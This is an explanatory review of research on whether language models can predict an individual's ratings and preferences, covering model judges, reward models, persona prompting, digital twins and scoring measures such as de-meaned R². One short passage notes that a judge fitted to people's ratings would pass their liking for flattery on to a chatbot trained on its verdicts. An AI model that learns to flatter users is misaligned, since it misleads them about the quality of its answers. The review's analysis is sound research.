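# How faithfully a language model can adopt another person's evaluative standpoint

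## What it means to judge as someone else would

Developers and researchers increasingly ask language models to rate, rank or approve things as a particular person or group would. They use the answers to compare AI systems and to train new ones. A person's *evaluative standpoint* is the set of standards by which they rate, rank or approve things. A model has adopted that standpoint if its verdicts match the person's own.

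Suppose that two people, Ruth and Tom, each type "Does God exist?" into a chatbot and get the same reply, which lays out arguments on both sides and declines to choose. Ruth, who is religious, finds the reply respectful and gives it 90 out of 100. Tom, who is not, finds it evasive and gives it 20. A researcher then gives a language model the reply and a short description of Tom, and asks what score Tom gave. Real people do disagree like this. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found seven religious and seven irreligious participants who had asked chatbots this question, and preferences still differed from person to person when the topic was held fixed. Knowing that Tom is irreligious doesn't settle how he will score the reply, because Ruth could as easily have been irritated by its neutrality and Tom content with it.

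Tom is the *target person*, the real person whose judgement the model has to predict. The description of him in the prompt is a *persona*, which can be as brief as an age band and a gender or as detailed as hundreds of survey answers. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) allows personas to include demographic facts, indicators of behaviour and whatever people write about themselves.

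### Why not ask Tom?

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". The PRISM participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or roughly £16,000 for 1,500 people and 68,371 ratings, before platform fees and the researchers' time. Speed is the harder limit, because a chatbot in training writes new replies at every step. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such training usually runs for thousands or millions of batches, which produces more replies than any panel of people could read.

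The people who do give ratings are also few. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on the preferences of about 40 contractors, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Amin, Tian and colleagues note in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) that recruiting raters from small or intersectional groups is sometimes impossible. When Kirk and colleagues let a sample from one group, such as men, pick the chatbot for everybody, people outside the group tended to get one they liked less.

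### Model judges

A *model judge* is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a human rater. In the standard version the prompt contains a question, two answers and instructions: compare the answers, ignore their order and length, explain briefly, then finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. A program reads off the letter. The judge can also score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or answer yes or no to a question about it. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write all of these as one formula:

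$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the thing being evaluated, $C$ is the context (the instructions and anything else in the prompt), $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation the model generates from them.

A model's verdict can depend too much on the details of the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Their remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only when both verdicts agree. With precautions of this kind, GPT-4 matched human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as humans matched each other.

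That figure did a lot to make model judges popular, but it doesn't measure how well a model predicts the judgements of a particular person like Tom. The model is prompted to be an impartial judge, and its score is its agreement with whoever happened to vote. On pairs where most people prefer the same answer, a judge can score well by choosing that answer without knowing anything about the voter. To predict Tom's judgements, a model has to get all its information about him from $C$. Dong and colleagues put a persona there. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses earlier judgements by the same person, and defines the task as predicting, given an evaluator $e_j$, a conversation $c$ and two candidate replies $r^A$ and $r^B$, whether $e_j$ prefers A, prefers B or is neutral.

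### Reward models

A *reward model* scores each output, and developers use the scores to train another model. They usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a reply into a single number. They then train it so that this number fits human choices. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one.

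The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If reply A has score $r_A$ and reply B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

$P$ depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. Training minimises $-\ln P$ for the choice the rater made, so the loss is largest when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice.

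Suppose the model gives the even-handed reply about God (A) a score of 1.2 and a blunter one (B) a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.69. If the next rater chooses A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the gap by more. If seven out of ten raters choose A, these changes cancel out when the predicted probability is 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. More generally, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimising the loss moves the predicted win rates towards the win rates in the data.

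The formula has no term for who is choosing. It gives each item a single underlying strength and treats each choice as a noisy reflection of those strengths. A win rate of 0.7 could mean that seven out of ten people firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B, or that all ten waver but lean towards A. The reward model learns the same gap in scores in both cases, and A gets the higher score even when the rater is one of the three who prefer B. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

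Many developers now use a model judge to produce the preference pairs that train reward models, so whatever the judge gets wrong about people becomes part of the training signal.

### One person, the average, or the spread

"What would people like Tom say?" has at least three answers. One is Tom's own rating. Another is the average rating in his group, which Amin and colleagues define as the expected judgement of a randomly drawn member. The third is the spread of ratings in the group, meaning how many people love the reply, hate it, or fall in between. A prediction can be right about one of these and wrong about another. In an invented example, Ruth, Tom and three of their friends all rate the even-handed reply.

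| | Ruth | Tom | Ines | Karl | Mei | Mean | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 90 | 20 | 85 | 25 | 80 | 60 | |
| Flat prediction | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Shuffled prediction | 20 | 90 | 25 | 85 | 80 | 60 | 52 |
| Shifted prediction | 80 | 10 | 75 | 15 | 70 | 50 | 10 |

The flat prediction gets the average exactly right but matches none of the five people. The shuffled prediction contains the same five numbers, so it also gets the average right, along with the spread, but it puts four of the five people on the wrong side. A judge could produce it by assuming that religious people dislike hedging. The shifted prediction gets the average wrong by 10 points but is still by far the best guide to what Tom will say.

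The flat prediction also beats the shuffled one on average miss, 30 points against 52. A judge that predicts the same answer for everyone can look better than one that tries to tell people apart and fails, so it helps to separate the *item mean*, the average human answer to one question or rating task, from a person's *deviation*, the distance between that person's answer and the item mean. Tom's deviation here is −40. *Individual fidelity* is success at predicting deviations as well as item means, and whether a study can detect it depends on the scoring measure.

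### PRISM, OpinionQA and DICES

Much of the research reuses the same few collections of human judgements.

PRISM contains the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked with 21 different chatbots in late 2023. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. Each person also filled in a demographic survey and described, in their own words, how an AI should behave and what they value. The sample leans White, Western and educated, and everyone speaks English. PRISM is a good source of personas, but it is awkward to use for calculating the average rating of a reply, because participants wrote their own prompts and two people seldom rated the same reply.

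*PRISM-X*, a follow-up experiment to PRISM, shows that a model can predict a group's preferences well while predicting individuals' preferences poorly. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants to compare four chatbots, then gave GPT-4o each person's profile and the transcripts and asked it to rank the chatbots as that person would. The overall simulated ranking was close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.99. That is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only four chatbots to rank, and the simulation swapped the top two. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite only 40.1% of the time. Chance is 25%, and people's own ratings and rankings, given minutes apart, agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones also have trouble predicting individuals' judgments. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations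 of Educational Feedback?* (2026), many models' predictions of single learners' ratings correlated with the real ones at only about 0.1 when the prompt included no examples. The best correlation with examples was 0.479, from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center put to large panels of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. For each question, it gives the share of people who chose each option, both in the whole population and in 60 demographic groups, so it is the natural test of whether a model reproduces the spread of views. One model tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. That may match the most common answer in some groups, but it doesn't match how any real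 group divides. OpinionQA covers only the United States, and its questions ask for opinions about the world, so it offers little direct evidence of how people rate chatbot replies.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Raters marked each conversation as safe, unsafe or unsure on several criteria. Most such projects use three to five raters per conversation, but one part of DICES has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States. The other part has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans, who were recruited for balance across age and ethnic groups (the team later discarded 19 of them for careless work). This second part provides a reliable mean rating for each conversation and each person's deviation from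 it, which PRISM lacks, but it supports only thin personas based on gender, age group and ethnicity.

### What predicting a verdict does not require

A model's ability to speak fluently as someone is weak evidence that it can predict what that person would choose. Kirk and colleagues ran a second version of the PRISM-X simulation in which GPT-4o played the participant throughout, holding its own conversations with the four chatbots before ranking them. It identified the real person's favourite 32.3% of the time, down from 40.1% in the first version. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the role-playing model ranked conversations that the person never had. Still, the simulated users brought up different topics from the real ones and were much more similar to one another.

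Sharing Tom's values is different from being able to adopt his standpoint. Santurkar and colleagues separate the two by asking each question once with no context and once with an instruction such as to pretend to be a Democrat. The answer without context shows the *model default*, the judgement a model gives with no information about the target person. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) does much the same for reward models, turning their scores for each possible answer into a distribution of opinions. A model whose default matches Tom's view will predict Tom well and Ruth badly, even if it cannot adopt anyone's standpoint, so cases where the person and the default disagree are a better test of that ability.

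Psychologists usually test theory of mind by asking about other people's factual beliefs, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Language models do well on many of these tests, as Amin and colleagues note, but the answer can usually be worked out from what the person has and hasn't seen. Ruth and Tom saw the same reply and could agree on every fact about it, including how much it hedged, and still be 70 points apart.

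### Now or on reflection

Tom gave his 20 on the spot, and he might give a different number after a night's sleep or an argument with Ruth. PRISM raises this concern about its own data. It notes that people may prefer things that work against their interests, such as chatbots that act human, even though there is evidence that this does harm, and that a group that deliberates may reach different conclusions from people asked one at a time.

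It is easier to show that people's views last than that they would survive reflection. When PRISM-X participants were shown what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This suggests that their general principles were stable, but it does not test whether they would stand by a particular rating after thinking it over. Nearly all the evidence on model judges concerns ratings and survey answers that people gave once, without deliberation.

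With length held constant, PRISM-X participants rated conversations about 2.3 points higher out of 100 for each step up a ten-point scale of sycophancy, which measured how flattering and agreeable the conversations were. A judge that predicted those ratings perfectly would also reproduce the preference for flattery, and a chatbot trained on its verdicts would learn to flatter users.

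## How closeness to a real person is measured

The same predictions can score very well or very badly depending on the measure. Suppose three people answer question 1 with 80, 70 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and question 2 with 30, 40 and 20. A flat model predicts the mean answer to each question for everyone, 80 and then 30. A ranking model predicts 70, 60 and 80 on question 1, and 40, 50 and 30 on question 2. It ranks the three people correctly on both questions, but every prediction is off by 10 points.

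| Measure | Flat model | Ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 90% |
| Correlation over all six answers | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Correlation across questions, for each person | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation across people, for each question | none | 1 |
| De-meaned R² | none | 0.40 |

The flat model has the higher accuracy, and it tells nobody apart.

### Accuracy

On a numerical scale, accuracy is one minus the error as a share of the scale's range:

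$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{prediction} - \text{answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The flat model misses by 0, 10 and 10 points on each question, an average of 6.7, so its accuracy is 93.3%. When the options have no order, accuracy is the share of exact matches.

Even random answers score well above zero, so 93% should not be read as close to perfect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies on digital twins, which are language models prompted with a long record of one real person's earlier answers. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. If real answers fell evenly along a scale, a model that always picked the midpoint would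 score 0.75.

Accuracy also tends to be higher for predictions close to the typical answer, which is why the flat prediction beat the shuffled one for Ruth, Tom and their friends. The single guess with the smallest average error is the median answer, which is often close to the item mean.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so nobody should expect a model to reach 100% accuracy. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 88 of the survey questions a second time, and people reproduced their earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy. Digital twins of these people reached 71.72%, or about 88% of the human figure.

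That ratio is high partly because random guessing alone scored 59.17%, which is 72% of the human figure. The twins close 56% of the gap between random guessing and the human figure.

The ratio can exceed 100% because a person's earlier answer is a noisy predictor of their next one. Let $V$ be the variance of people's deviations from the item mean, and let $r$ be the correlation between their deviations on the two occasions. If the item mean and the variance stay the same, the average squared gap between a person's two answers is $2V(1-r)$. Predicting the item mean gives an average squared error of $V$. So when $r$ is below 0.5, the item mean predicts Tom's next answer better than his last answer does.

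### Correlating across questions or across people

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, even if one set is higher overall. Researchers can compute it across questions for one person or across people for one question, and the two results mean different things.

Across questions, the flat model correlates perfectly with all three people, because they and the model all answer question 1 higher than question 2. (With only two questions, any correct order gives a correlation of 1. With more questions, the flat model's correlation would usually be below 1 but still high.) A model can do well on this measure just by having a good idea of which questions get high answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example. Simulations given only a person's demographics had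 a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, but their average error, 0.65 on a five-point scale, was the same as the error from predicting the sample mean for everybody.

Psychologists who study how well people judge strangers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* distinguishes between profile accuracy, which means judging the relative levels of one person's traits correctly, and trait accuracy, which means judging correctly who has more of a given trait. A judge can get a good profile score by assuming that the stranger is like most people. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* therefore distinguishes between normative accuracy, which comes from knowing what people are generally like, and distinctive accuracy, which comes from knowing something about the particular person.

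Correlating predictions with real answers across people, one question at a time, avoids the problem. The flat model gives everyone the same prediction, so its correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. The correlation for their twins averaged 0.197, compared with 0.145 for personas with demographics only. They say 0.197 is about the size of the correlation between height and intelligence.

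Correlation ignores how far off the predictions are. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic persona might predict 3 for both, and a full persona might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions miss by one point, but only the full persona ranks the two people correctly. In one of their studies, the full persona similarly raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy barely changed, from 0.892 to 0.907.

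An error in the overall level of the predictions is easier to repair than an error in how they distinguish one person from another. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that researchers can use a sample of human answers to correct a shift that all the predictions share. Those answers can't add information about individuals to predictions that contain none.

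### Scoring only the deviations

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, subtract the item mean before they correlate anything. If $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to item $i$, $\hat z_{pi}$ the model's prediction and $\bar z_i$ the average human answer, then

$$d_{pi} = z_{pi} - \bar z_i, \qquad \hat d_{pi} = \hat z_{pi} - \bar z_i, \qquad \text{de-meaned } R^2 = \operatorname{Corr}(d, \hat d)^2$$

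with the correlation taken over every person and item together. The result is the share of the variation in people's deviations that a straight-line rule could predict from the model's output. The flat model's deviations are all zero, so it earns nothing.

The ranking model sorts people perfectly but scores 0.40 because its predictions are too low on one question and too high on the other. Subtracting the model's own average for each question instead of the human average would raise its score to 1. On their main set of predictions, Ahn and colleagues got 4.44% with the human average and 5.70% with the model's own, so the choice makes little difference to their conclusion. De-meaned R² is also incomplete, because predictions that deviate in exactly the right pattern but only a tenth as far as people do would still score 100%.

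### The item mean against four sets of predictions

Ahn and colleagues took predictions from four existing datasets and compared each with the average answer that other participants gave to the same item, a baseline that uses no information about the target person. They split the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers from the other four, so nobody's own answer contributed to their baseline prediction.

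The Megastudy is the collection of studies by Peng and colleagues, and Twin-2K-500 is the survey by Toubia and colleagues. ANES is an American election survey from 2016. SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments. Its predictions come from Socrates, a 14-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on 170 of the experiments. Ahn and colleagues tested Socrates on the remaining 40.

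| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The item mean does better every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The median, another constant guess, should do at least as well for this kind of error.

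Personas add some information about individuals to the models' predictions. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never rose above 0.036%, compared with 4.44% for the correct pairing.

How can a model with some information about a person lose to a baseline with none? Part of the answer is that the model has to guess the item means, and in the Megastudy its guesses were off by 8.6 points on average. The other part is spread. Suppose a model gets every item mean right, its predictions vary $k$ times as much as human answers do, and they correlate with people's deviations at $r$. Its average squared error is

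$$V(1 + k^2 - 2kr)$$

which is smaller than the item mean's $V$ only if $k$ is less than $2r$. In the Megastudy, $k$ was about 0.63 and $r$ about 0.24, so $2r$ was only 0.48. These are rough figures, and the published accuracies use absolute rather than squared error, but they suggest that GPT-4.1 would have struggled to beat the baseline even with perfect item means. Its predictions varied less than people do, and still varied too much given how weakly they tracked the real differences.

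Few researchers have checked for this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people. Of the 52 empirical papers that supported the practice, 35 tested only averages or similar group-level results, 11 also tested distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of those six reported an item-mean baseline. One of the six, Dong and colleagues' study of personalised judges, has no baseline that always chooses the majority's preference.

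### Stable signal and noise

A de-meaned R² of 5% would be respectable if people's deviations were nearly all random. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used the 49 items in Twin-2K-500 that had suitable scales and that participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They split each answer into parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{item mean} + \text{person signal} + \text{question-specific signal} + \text{noise}$$

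The person signal is a general tendency, such as giving high ratings to most things. The question-specific signal (the paper's term is "person-by-item signal") is anything else in a person's answer to a particular question that stays the same from one occasion to the next. Noise is the part that changes. If Tom is generally a harsh rater but is reliably harsher on even-handed answers about God, his general harshness is person signal and the extra harshness is question-specific signal.

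The split works because only the stable parts can make two answers from the same person agree. Ahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to both rounds of answers and estimated how much each part contributes to the variance in deviations:

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Question-specific signal | 54.8% |
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The stable parts add up to 61.2%, which is the test-retest ceiling for de-meaned R² if the noise is unrelated to the predictions. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.28% is about 9% of that ceiling, so human inconsistency can't be the main reason for its low score.

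The question-specific signal is about 8.5 times as large as the person signal, and it matters even more than that ratio when a model judge has to say which of two replies Tom prefers. Tom's general harshness lowers both ratings equally and cancels out, so only the item means and the question-specific signal affect the choice.

GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the person signal and a tenth of the question-specific signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered only 58% of the question-specific signal, because those answers contain noise too. The question-specific signal makes up 54.8 points of the variance and noise makes up 37.5, leaving aside a small shift in people's general level. The expected recovery is therefore 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, close to the 58% that Ahn and colleagues measured.

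Recovery depended heavily on the question. On ten items about people's own support for policies, GPT-4.1-mini's predictions accounted for 13.4 points of the variance through question-specific signal, out of roughly 56 available. On 29 other items, mostly unrelated to policy, they accounted for 0.4 points out of roughly 50. The personas included political party and ideology, which help a lot in predicting someone's view of a policy but perhaps very little in predicting how that person would respond to a puzzle about probabilities.

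### Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning

Telling the model more about a person improves its predictions. With GPT-4.1 set to give its most likely answer, de-meaned R² in the Megastudy was 0.10% with no persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record of a person's earlier survey answers. But the full record drew on hundreds of questions and still left more than 95% of the variance in deviations unexplained. Ahn and colleagues estimate that it recovered 9% of the question-specific signal, although they had to use a ceiling from Twin-2K-500 because Megastudy participants answered each question only once.

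Changing the model made little difference. With full personas, GPT-5 scored 2.19%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.14% and DeepSeek 3.44%. These models ran at their default randomness, which tends to lower the score, so it is fairer to compare them with GPT-4.1 at its default setting, which scored 3.05%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek scored slightly higher than that.

To test whether the survey records contain enough information to predict a person's deviations, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small to avoid overfitting. For each item, they fitted it to other participants' survey records and deviations, then predicted the deviations of people left out of the fitting. It scored 9.00% in the Megastudy and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. This shows that the records contain usable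 information that the language models miss, although the comparison is unequal because the regression uses other people's answers to the question it has to predict and the language models don't. Even with plenty of relevant data, this simple method reaches only a quarter of the ceiling in Twin-2K-500, so prompting may not be the only reason the language models score low.

Fine-tuning, which here means further training on human answers, reduced the recovery of question-specific signal in both direct comparisons. Recovery fell from 4.31 points of variance to 1.71 in the Megastudy and from 5.67 to 0.52 in Twin-2K-500. The tuned models would have scored better on a test of diversity. In the Megastudy, the spread of their predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. By the formula above, predictions with that much spread need a correlation of at least 0.47 to beat the item mean, and the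 tuned models' correlation was far lower. The correlation between predicted and real item means also fell, from 0.77 to 0.59.

The SocSci210 results suggest that fine-tuning helps a model with experiments in its training data but not with new ones. One version of Socrates scored 7.57% on the experiments it was trained on and 0.73% on new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 1.50% and 1.77% on the same two sets.

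### Two verdicts on the same twins

Toubia and colleagues built twins from people's survey records and reported that the twins predicted individuals well. Peng and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, later built twins from the same records and called their performance "underwhelming". The studies used different questions, but Ahn and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the scoring.

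Toubia and colleagues divided the twins' accuracy by people's retest accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that calculation, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, close to the published ratio. Predicting the average answer to each question, which uses no information about the individual, reached 92.6%. Peng and colleagues instead correlated answers across people for each question, a measure that gives no credit for predicting the average, and got 0.197. Both results are correct. The twins' answers are usually close to the person's own, mostly because people tend to give similar answers.

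### Where the result may not hold

Most of the predictions that Ahn and colleagues scored come from GPT-3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and a small open model. The most recent models they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are well behind the current ones.

Newer evidence is more encouraging for some kinds of question. Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a two-hour interview with each of 1,052 Americans, along with their answers to other survey questions, and asked it to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Always choosing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. Using demographic personas raised this only to 60.4%. With the interview and survey answers together, the model was right 72.8% of the time, while people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. The model therefore closed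 about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the retest figure, far more than it could have by predicting the average answer to each question. Its error on the five personality traits was also lower, at 0.47 compared with 0.65 for the sample mean.

In economic games with real money, the same simulations did no better than predicting the sample mean. Their average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the persona, compared with 0.28 for the sample mean. People repeating their own choices had an error of 0.21, so there was room to improve. A likely explanation is that the model does well when the persona includes answers to similar questions, as it did for the attitude survey, and poorly when it has to extrapolate to a different kind of behaviour. The policy items in Twin-2K-500 fit this explanation, and so does the range within ANES, where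 R² for single items ran from 0.05% for patriotism to 21.42% for ideology.

Fine-tuning also looks better in this setting. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and their answers to the target questions, and its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. This is similar to testing Socrates on its training experiments, where it had also been trained on people's answers to the same questions.

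The 61.2% ceiling comes from one dataset and one interval of about four weeks. Ahn and colleagues kept only items with ordered answers and fixed endpoints, mainly survey questions and tasks from behavioural experiments. The stability of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and the share of that stability that is specific to the reply, could be quite different.

The item-mean baseline also has the advantage of using human answers to the same item, which a model judge doesn't have in practice. When a chatbot in training produces a new reply, nobody has rated it, so there is no item mean, and a model that can estimate one is useful even if it has no information about Tom. Researchers can compute the baseline for testing on DICES, whose raters shared the same conversations, but not for most of PRISM. To measure a ceiling as well, they would need some of the DICES raters to rate the same conversations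 again.

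## Predicting a person's judgements from a description of them

The usual way to predict how a particular person would answer a question is to put a description of them in the prompt and ask the model for their answer. The model stays the same from one person to the next, and only the description changes.

### From a description to a prediction

Peng and colleagues wrote this prompt in four lengths. The shortest has an empty placeholder where the description would go, so the model gives its default answer. The demographic version lists a person's answers to 14 questions, including region, age, education, religion and political party. The full version contains all 500 answers the person gave in Twin-2K-500, the survey by Toubia and colleagues. Of the 500 questions, 279 are about personality, 85 test cognitive ability, and the rest cover economic preferences, experiments on biases and whether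 the person would buy certain products at certain prices. This version is about 128,000 characters long. A summary version cuts this to about 13,000 by replacing answers with scores, so that 44 personality questions become five numbers with percentiles.

The new survey, with the answers blanked out, follows the description. The model fills in its predictions in a fixed format, and a program checks them and repeats the request if any are missing or impossible.

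Park and colleagues use much the same procedure with Claude Opus 5.5. Their prompt tells the model to answer exactly as the person would, gives it the material about them, and asks up to four questions at a time. When the material includes survey answers, the researchers first remove the answers they want to predict. For personality questions, they remove every answer about the same trait.

Peng and colleagues describe the process in Bayesian terms. The model default acts as a prior, and the description shifts it towards an answer that suits the person. With a short description, the shift depends on associations the model learned in training. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) points out that telling a model someone is 65 may also change its assumptions about their health, income and retirement. That is a problem for an experimenter who wants to vary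 age alone. When the aim is to predict a real 65-year-old's judgements, the added assumptions help if they are true of that person and mislead otherwise.

A long description gives the model more evidence about how the person would answer. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, though the interviewer never asked it, and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half or so, the model has to rely on looser associations.

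### The first test of a personalised judge

By 2024 researchers were already using language models to judge whether a chatbot had adapted well to a particular user, mostly without checking that the models could do so accurately. Dong and colleagues ran the first direct test. They gave a model a persona, a subjective question and two responses, and asked which response the real person preferred, so guessing would be right half the time.

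GPT-4, which had the highest average accuracy of the four models tested, was right 73% of the time on PRISM, 64% on OpinionQA, and 59% on Empathetic Conversations, a dataset of people's reactions to distressing news articles. It reached 95% on a set of Reddit posts, but one of the two responses there explicitly matched the persona, so the task was closer to reading comprehension.

Dong and colleagues blame much of the poor performance on what they call persona sparsity, meaning that the description may not bear on the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't help much in guessing what they like to drink. A longer description won't fix this unless it includes relevant facts.

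Their own results suggest that the persona hardly mattered on PRISM. When they cut it down to only its least important feature, GPT-4 was right on 723 of 995 pairs, or 72.7%. With the whole persona it was right on 720 of 991, also 72.7%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 was picking the reply that most people would prefer. On OpinionQA the persona helped a little. Accuracy was 63.4% with the whole persona and 58.8% with only the least important feature.

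A judge that can detect when the description is irrelevant could still be useful. Dong and colleagues therefore prompted each model for a certainty score from 1 to 100 and counted scores of about 80 or more as confident.

| GPT-4 | Confident cases | Correct when confident | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 120 of 991 | 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 | 80% | 60% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 4 of 506 | 100% | 59% |

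The confident predictions were much more accurate, but they covered only 12% of the PRISM pairs and 16% of the OpinionQA questions. Filtering by confidence also did not help with every model. GPT-3.5 was confident about nearly every OpinionQA question and no more accurate on those than on the rest.

It also isn't clear that GPT-4's certainty measured how much the persona revealed. It seemed to on OpinionQA, where GPT-4 was confident about only 10 of 3,015 questions when given just the least important feature. On PRISM, with the persona reduced in the same way, it was confident about 92 pairs and right on 88% of them. High certainty there probably meant that one reply was plainly better than the other, which doesn't help in deciding whether Tom is an exception.

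Dong and colleagues also gave the descriptions to crowd workers. The majority vote of three workers was right on 63% of 300 OpinionQA questions, and GPT-4 was right on 62%. This fits the idea that the descriptions contained too little information. On confident cases, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time and the workers 71%, but those figures come from 48 questions for GPT-4 and 42 for the workers, far too few to tell whether GPT-4 was better.

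These results all come from older models. Park and colleagues have since asked Claude Opus 5.5 for the probability of each possible answer, for 200 people. Its probabilities were well calibrated even when the persona was thin, meaning that answers given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. The researchers also scored the probabilities on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the whole sample's distribution of answers. With a demographic persona the score was 0.03, so the probabilities carried almost no information about the individual. With an interview and survey answers, the score was 0.28.

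### Two-hour interviews and the 85% figure

Park and colleagues tried to make personas more detailed by interviewing people for two hours each. An AI interviewer used a script from the American Voices Project, a Stanford study of how Americans live. It asked participants for their life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing, and made up its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

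The first version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used GPT-4o, and became known for its 85% figure. Peng and colleagues explain that this figure is the simulations' accuracy on the General Social Survey divided by people's own retest accuracy. It is easy to misread as the share of answers the simulations got right.

The current version, under its new title, reports the plain accuracies. The last column here divides them by 79.5%, people's retest accuracy:

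| Information about the person | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph they wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

A method that uses no information about the individual scores 75% on this scale, so the original 85% was an improvement of only 10 percentage points.

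The gain came from having a lot of relevant detail. A paragraph in the person's own words did no better than demographics, but a random fifth of the interview still gave 67.1%. How people talked seems to matter little, because a bullet-point summary of what they said gave 68.7%, nearly as much as the full transcript.

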